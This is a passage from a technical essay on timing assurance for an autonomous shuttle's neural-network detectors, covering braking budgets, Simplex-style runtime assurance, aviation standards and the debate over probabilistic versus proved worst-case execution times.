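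The detectors' running time does not appear in the table. If the 60-millisecond limit is wrong, or the graphics processor stalls for a second, the shuttle makes an unnecessary stop within the cleared stretch. When a result is late, safety depends on the timer, the brake controller and the brakes, which are much easier to analyse than three neural networks on a graphics processor. Graydon and Bate report that static analysis has produced limits within 20% of the longest measured time for simple systems, but that complex caches can lead to overestimates of more than 100%.

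The choice of detector also leaves a safe fallback, because the shuttle can still brake if the time for a second detector unexpectedly runs out.

### The conditions in the time budget

The braking figure of 4 m/s² is plausible for a wet road but not for ice. At 1.5 m/s², the shuttle would need 37.6 metres to stop from full speed. To stop within 20 metres, it would have to travel at no more than about 7 metres per second. The shuttle therefore has to detect ice before it needs to brake, or its operator has to keep it off the road in freezing weather.

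The budget also assumes that the cleared stretch stays clear. A child running at 3 metres per second covers almost 9 metres in the time the shuttle may need to stop. The check has to allow for people near the road who might step onto it, and the shuttle has to slow down where parked vans could hide someone, because no worst-case execution time can make up for omitting these precautions.

The brake controller needs its own processor time, memory and power supply, so that whatever delays the detectors does not also delay the braking command. Graydon and Bate describe a way to specify such systems in which designers set a required probability of correct operation for each mode. In their example, full service must work with a probability of 0.999, but a reduced "limp home" mode must work with a probability of 0.99999 because there may be nothing left to replace it if it fails.

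### Letting a simple controller take over

The shuttle is a small example of *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor checks a complex component and switches control to a simpler one before the system becomes unsafe. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller for normal operation, a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a decision module that switches between them.

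The decision module works on the same principle as the run-time check on value. It leaves the complex controller in charge only if the simple one could still take over safely at the next opportunity. For the shuttle, let d be the remaining cleared distance in metres and v the speed in metres per second. It may wait another 100 milliseconds for a result if

d − 0.1v ≥ 0.23v + v²/8

The left side is the distance that will remain after the wait. The right side is the distance covered before the brakes reach full force plus the braking distance at 4 m/s². At 10 metres per second, at least 15.8 metres must remain.

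ASTM F3269 applies this approach to aircraft. ASTM International published the standard for drones in 2017 and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. Developers gather their strongest evidence for the monitor and the recovery function, which bound the behaviour of a component that they cannot fully verify. EASA describes a similar *safety net* for multicore processors. An applicant designs it assuming that part of the system will misbehave, and it must not depend on the source of the misbehaviour. For software at levels A and B, applicants who use a safety net must still look for interference and determine the WCET.

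A timer detects late results but not wrong ones, so the shuttle needs another check, such as a laser scanner and a short conventional program that brakes for any solid object in its path. If the program runs every 50 milliseconds and each run takes at most 20, the shuttle needs up to 15.4 metres to stop once an object comes within range.

The scanner and camera may still fail together, for instance in dense fog. A learned fog detector could warn of such conditions, but it might have the same weaknesses as the networks it monitors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a learned component that recognises unsuitable conditions will itself make errors. Detectors of unfamiliar objects can also fail, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task and may miss an object that differs from familiar ones in some other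 respect.

The decision module can also switch too late. It is designed for brakes that decelerate the shuttle at 4 m/s². If worn brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the shuttle needs 21 metres to stop and overshoots the cleared stretch. The engineer could measure the braking force at the start of each day and lower the permitted speed accordingly. The module also has to run on time, so it needs a worst-case bound and protection from other programs.

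Designers must decide how the system returns to normal. Graydon and Bate criticise scheduling research for handling this haphazardly and ask researchers to define when suspended tasks restart. If the shuttle resumed driving after a single "clear" result, it could alternate between braking and accelerating in a scene that the detectors handled poorly. Requiring ten good results in a row would delay the shuttle by only a second.

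Stopping is dangerous in some places. On a level crossing, a stopped shuttle would be in the path of a train, and in San Francisco stopped robotaxis held up an ambulance. The shuttle should therefore enter a crossing only if it is guaranteed to be able to leave, even if the detectors fail halfway. A second fallback could use the laser scanner to drive it slowly to the far side. This fallback also needs a worst-case bound, and the engineer has to show that the far side will stay free. An aircraft cannot stop, so its recovery function has to keep it flying.

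### How often the shuttle may be late

The shuttle can use the spare 3.2 metres to tolerate some late results, which reduces unnecessary stops that can cause rear-end collisions. Each late result it tolerates delays braking by another 100 milliseconds, or 1 metre of travel. It can accept three in a row and brake when the fourth is also missing, but this leaves only 0.2 metres to spare.

How often the shuttle stops depends on how late results cluster. Suppose one result in 1,000 is late. If late results were independent, four in a row would occur, and stop the shuttle, about once in 3,000 years of driving. In Kang's tests, the probability that another late result would follow was as high as 0.74. If that applied after every late result, and the average rate were still one in 1,000, the shuttle would stop about every 16 minutes.

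An attacker could put up a poster that slows down the detectors. The shuttle would still stop within the cleared stretch, because the time budget does not depend on how often the detectors are late. But the attacker could stop it at will, perhaps on a busy junction. The engineer can use the time budget to argue that such an attack would not cause a collision with something ahead, but needs separate evidence about traffic behind the shuttle and about attacks that make the detectors miss an object.

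### When to reopen the argument

A retrained network, a new graphics driver or a different power setting can change how often results are late. New surroundings can too, for example if the operator moves the shuttle from a business park to a shopping street. The engineer should list such changes in advance and specify which tests to repeat after each one.

Some changes will show only in service. In its existing guidance for machine learning, EASA expects developers to record enough data to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, reconstruct the inputs and outputs that led to it, and track long-term trends. For the shuttle, this means recording every late result, even those that did not trigger the brakes, and the distance left after every stop. If the longest run of late results grows from one to three over several months, the operator can act before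 the shuttle starts stopping in traffic.

Frequent retraining makes this harder. The National Academies point out that systems in the open world keep encountering new kinds of objects, so developers have to collect data on them and retrain the system. Each new version may recognise more objects, but it weakens the evidence gathered with the old one. EASA's proposed restriction on learning in service at least gives the engineer a fixed version to test. The time budget also limits how much of the evidence is weakened, because a new network does not alter the timer, the brake controller or the stopping distance.

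### Whether a small probability can replace a bound

Supporters of probabilistic timing evidence point out that no system is perfectly safe. Aviation authorities accept random hardware failures as long as catastrophic failures are rare enough, and the usual target is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Researchers in the European project PROARTIS proposed treating execution times the same way. If a program is less likely to exceed its time limit than its processor is to break down, they see little to gain from proving that it never will.

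They can also point out that proved bounds are uncertain, because some analysis tools have relied on incorrect information from manufacturers, as Graydon and Bate note. An exceedance probability at least makes part of the risk explicit, while a single number labelled "worst case" can look more certain than it is.

Critics reply that hardware wears out at a rate that manufacturers can measure on thousands of parts, whereas every copy of a program takes the same time given the same inputs and hardware state. Under DO-178C, too, developing software to a particular level does not give it a failure rate that engineers can use like a hardware part's. Processors with deliberately random timing weaken this objection but do not remove slow paths from the program.

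Graydon and Bate object more generally that distributions fitted to measured times do not include what the engineer doesn't know, so the resulting probability does not fully express how much confidence the tests deserve. *Confidence in Timing* distinguishes doubt about whether the reasoning is valid from doubt about the assumptions behind it. If an analysis gives an exceedance probability of 10⁻¹² per run, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the tests did not resemble service and the true rate is 10⁻⁴, the overall probability is about 10⁻⁷, or 100,000 times the calculated figure.

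The same calculation applies to a proved bound if there is one chance in 1,000 that the description of the chip is wrong, so neither number is the whole risk. A reviewer can, however, check a proof's assumptions one by one, such as the limit on each loop or the size of the cache. A statistical estimate is harder to review because it depends on the assumption that the tests included every relevant condition, and nobody can list the conditions that the testers failed to think of.

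Graydon and Bate use levels of confidence rather than a single probability in their braking example, because they do not know how to put a number on human error and similar sources of doubt. This is more honest than inventing a probability, but assessors have to judge whether the evidence justifies the level, and they may disagree.

The dispute matters less for the shuttle's detectors, because a late result leads to a stop and not directly to a collision. If the operator accepts one unnecessary stop in 100 hours, about 300 hours of representative driving without one would support that rate with 95% confidence. No such test could support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the brake controller, which has no backup. However, its program is short and its processor simple, so the engineer can prove a timing bound. The dispute is hardest to settle for a function that is too complex for a tight bound and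 has no simpler replacement, such as a learned flight controller for an aircraft that no conventional program can fly.
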